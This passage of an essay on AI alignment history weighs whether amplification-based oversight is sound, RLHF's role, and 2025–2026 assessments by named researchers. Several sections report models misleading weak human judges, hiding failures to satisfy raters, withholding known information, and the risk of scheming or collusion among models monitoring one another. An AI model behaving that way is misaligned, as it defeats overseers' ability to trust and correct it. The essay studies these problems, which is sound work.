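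But the case against crediting the amplified overseer doesn't depend on hindsight. Philosophers have to reconstruct whether Carnot's argument would have worked without caloric, because caloric was part of his reasoning. InstructGPT needs no such reconstruction, because it succeeded without an amplified overseer. Christiano had also described reward learning and amplification as separate components in March 2017, years before anyone knew which would succeed commercially. The hope of building an amplified overseer did motivate some of the people who developed RLHF, but it could do that even if the theory behind it was wrong.

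### Does it matter that nobody adopted amplification?

Companies had years to adopt amplification and chose not to, but this is also weak evidence that the idea is unsound. Companies can easily ignore a sound idea for supervising future systems while their current systems are selling well. Suppose, again for illustration, that they had an 85% chance of leaving amplification unused if the theory is sound and a 97% chance if it isn't. A 30% prior that the theory is sound would then fall to about 27%.

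There are at least five explanations for what happened, and they predict different things:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Unaided raters were good enough | Companies start helping raters when their judgement fails, first in difficult subjects such as programming. |
| Models were too weak to help | Experiments on assistance and decomposition work better as models improve. |
| Cheaper signals appeared | Models improve fastest where a program can check the answer, and amplification stays attractive for everything else. |
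| Companies had little incentive | Companies neglect even the versions that work, while public bodies and non-profits keep studying them. |
| The idea fails | Strong models and generous funding don't help, and errors grow over repeated rounds. |

Cheaper signals can't explain the early years, because OpenAI released InstructGPT before Anthropic published its work on AI feedback and well before DeepSeek showed what verifiable rewards could do. Contractors could judge most of what InstructGPT's customers wanted, so unaided raters were probably good enough at that stage. When companies later wanted better judgements on harder work, they sometimes experimented with helping raters, as OpenAI did with CriticGPT, but more often they had a model or a program do the judging. Pachocki writes that current algorithms generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify,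 as the cheaper-signals explanation predicts.

Casper and colleagues give some support to the explanation based on incentives. They expected limited budgets to lead companies to cut corners, for example by taking free feedback from users. OpenAI later did something like this with the thumbs-up buttons in ChatGPT. But OpenAI's creation of a Superalignment team suggests that companies had some interest in the problem, though the team lasted less than a year.

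The weakness of the models was a good explanation in 2021, but it is less convincing now. Christiano says his first guess at the model size needed was about a hundred times too small. However, today's leading models are far more capable than anything he had then.

In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike reported that for much of 2025 Anthropic had focused its scalable oversight research on "hard fuzzy tasks," which are difficult tasks whose answers are hard to score. The research hadn't made much progress. Leike didn't know why, but his best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which his team had labels don't benefit from reasoning, so techniques that rely on reasoning didn't help.

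This is some evidence, from a well-funded group with strong models, that the idea fails. But Leike guesses that the choice of tasks was to blame. The physicist Pierre Duhem described the general problem in 1906. A hypothesis makes testable predictions only in combination with other assumptions, such as those about the instruments, so when a prediction fails, it is hard to tell which assumption was wrong. An experiment on amplification tests the theory along with a particular model, a way of splitting the task, a set of instructions for the judges and an answer key. Ought's film experiment failed partly because its rules kept experts from explaining their rebuttals, and the book summaries partly because the models could read only a few pages at a time.

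These are fair excuses, but if every failure can be excused, no result can count against the theory. The usual remedy is to state in advance the conditions under which the theory should work. Christiano came close to doing this when he named a model size. His revised estimate should count for less than his original one because he made it after seeing the results, and a third estimate would count for less still.

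Four of the explanations can all be partly right at the same time. They are compatible with the theory being either sound or unsound, because a company that never needs amplification will never find out whether it works.

### Was RLHF a necessary first step?

Christiano, who never argued that RLHF would be enough, defended his work on it in early 2023 as a basic solution that had to exist before anyone could make much progress on harder problems. Few people want to fix a flaw in a method nobody has built. RLHF also supplied a component that debate and recursive reward modelling would need anyway.

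Christiano also thought the practical experience was valuable. Yudkowsky often dismissed alignment plans as too complicated to work, but Christiano thought some were not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants for the raters. Researchers could build them in small steps and correct mistakes along the way.

In the same defence, he warned against treating progress on RLHF as progress on alignment. He wanted researchers to show that their work addressed an important failure. One of his examples was training models to give more correct answers where people can't easily judge the results and no other feedback is available. Another was finding cases where a model seems to have information that it leaves out of its answers.

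Critics replied that a first step is worth little if the approach can't work. Worse, they said, it might hide that fact by giving everyone a sense of progress. Christiano agreed that this would be a powerful objection if the approach was hopeless. He thought the arguments for hopelessness were weakest on timing, since nearly all the predicted difficulties begin after models reach human ability and nobody knows how long after. He also considered it an open question whether models would become deceptive despite simple countermeasures. He thought the existing arguments made this plausible but couldn't justify a probability of 90% rather than 50%.

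John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thought RLHF could do active harm. His example in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* is a software manager who penalises developers whenever their changes produce more error messages. The developers respond by removing the messages. The manager's numbers improve, but the software starts to fail silently, so nobody notices the problems or can fix them. Wentworth believed RLHF does the same to AI, because it trains models to stop doing whatever looks bad to people.

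Christiano answered that RLHF makes these failures easier to study. Researchers can train a model on a weak overseer's judgements and have a stronger overseer check the results. Wen and colleagues later did roughly this, with hurried judges as the weak overseer and an answer key in place of the stronger one. They found models misleading people, as Wentworth feared. So far, both Christiano and Wentworth have a point, but there may be no stronger overseer to check the most difficult tasks.

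In another exchange, the two men traced their disagreement to whether judging work is easier than doing it. Wentworth thought it is easier only when the judge is already close to perfect. If he is right, giving a person somewhat better assistants won't help much, and both amplification and recursive reward modelling fail. RLHF's success doesn't refute him, because the tasks that made ChatGPT a commercial success are mostly ones where judging is plainly easier, such as writing stories, which people can judge without being able to write good ones themselves.

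Casper and colleagues took a position between the two. They separated the RLHF problems that better methods could solve from those that require something other than RLHF, which they called fundamental. They thought companies could reduce raters' careless mistakes and give raters more of the relevant information. The fundamental problems included people's inability to judge difficult tasks and the possibility that they could be misled. This view is consistent with Christiano's that RLHF needed an addition, but it leaves open whether amplification is the right one.

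### Assessments from 2025 and 2026

By late 2025 some people were claiming that the evidence favoured amplification. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, argued that overseeing systems smarter than people is hard because there is no ground truth. When a person can read a transcript and see what went wrong, developers can fix the problem and try again, but they can't rely on this when the mistakes are too subtle for anyone to notice.

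One reader replied that each aligned model can help align a slightly smarter successor, and that most of the evidence pointed to "iterated distillation and amplification working". The reader cited an experiment in which people without expertise, helped by a model, successfully supervised a stronger model. The experiment is evidence that a single step can work, but the theory needs the step to work repeatedly.

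Hubinger agreed that this was the main plan and thought it had a reasonable chance of working. He worried that the gap between successive models would widen, because he thought capabilities were growing exponentially. Another researcher objected that the gap looks steady when measured with chess-style ratings. In Hubinger's experience, Anthropic still relied heavily on people checking models directly, so it had not yet had to depend on a chain of models.

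Leike was more optimistic in January 2026. Anthropic's models had become much better behaved over the previous year, often through simple changes to their training. But he thought researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode". Those changes worked because people could still read and understand the models' outputs. He no longer thought researchers needed to align a superintelligence themselves, as long as they had a model that was about as good as they were at alignment research and trustworthy enough to take over the job. A reader objected that scientists catch one another's mistakes because they make different ones, while copies of one model may all miss the same thing.

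Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, wrote in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that models had arguably passed the point where reliable human supervision could keep them safe, yet their alignment was still improving. He concluded that the field had avoided a possible plateau "as RLHF runs out of steam". He credited this to the absence of significant scheming or collusion, which lets developers use models to monitor other models.

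Some readers thought Barak was claiming to have refuted a prediction nobody had made. They argued that people could still give models a useful training signal, and that the original worry was about systems well beyond human ability. Barak answered that models already outperform the typical data labeler on many tasks. Even if he is right, amplification was supposed to produce an overseer better than the best unaided expert, which is a much higher standard than a typical labeler.

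In September 2026 Pachocki called RLHF a great example of alignment progress closely tied to general AI progress. This is a fair description of its history, and Christiano had warned about that association. But Pachocki also wrote that machine intelligence was starting to exceed people's in transformative ways, and that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.
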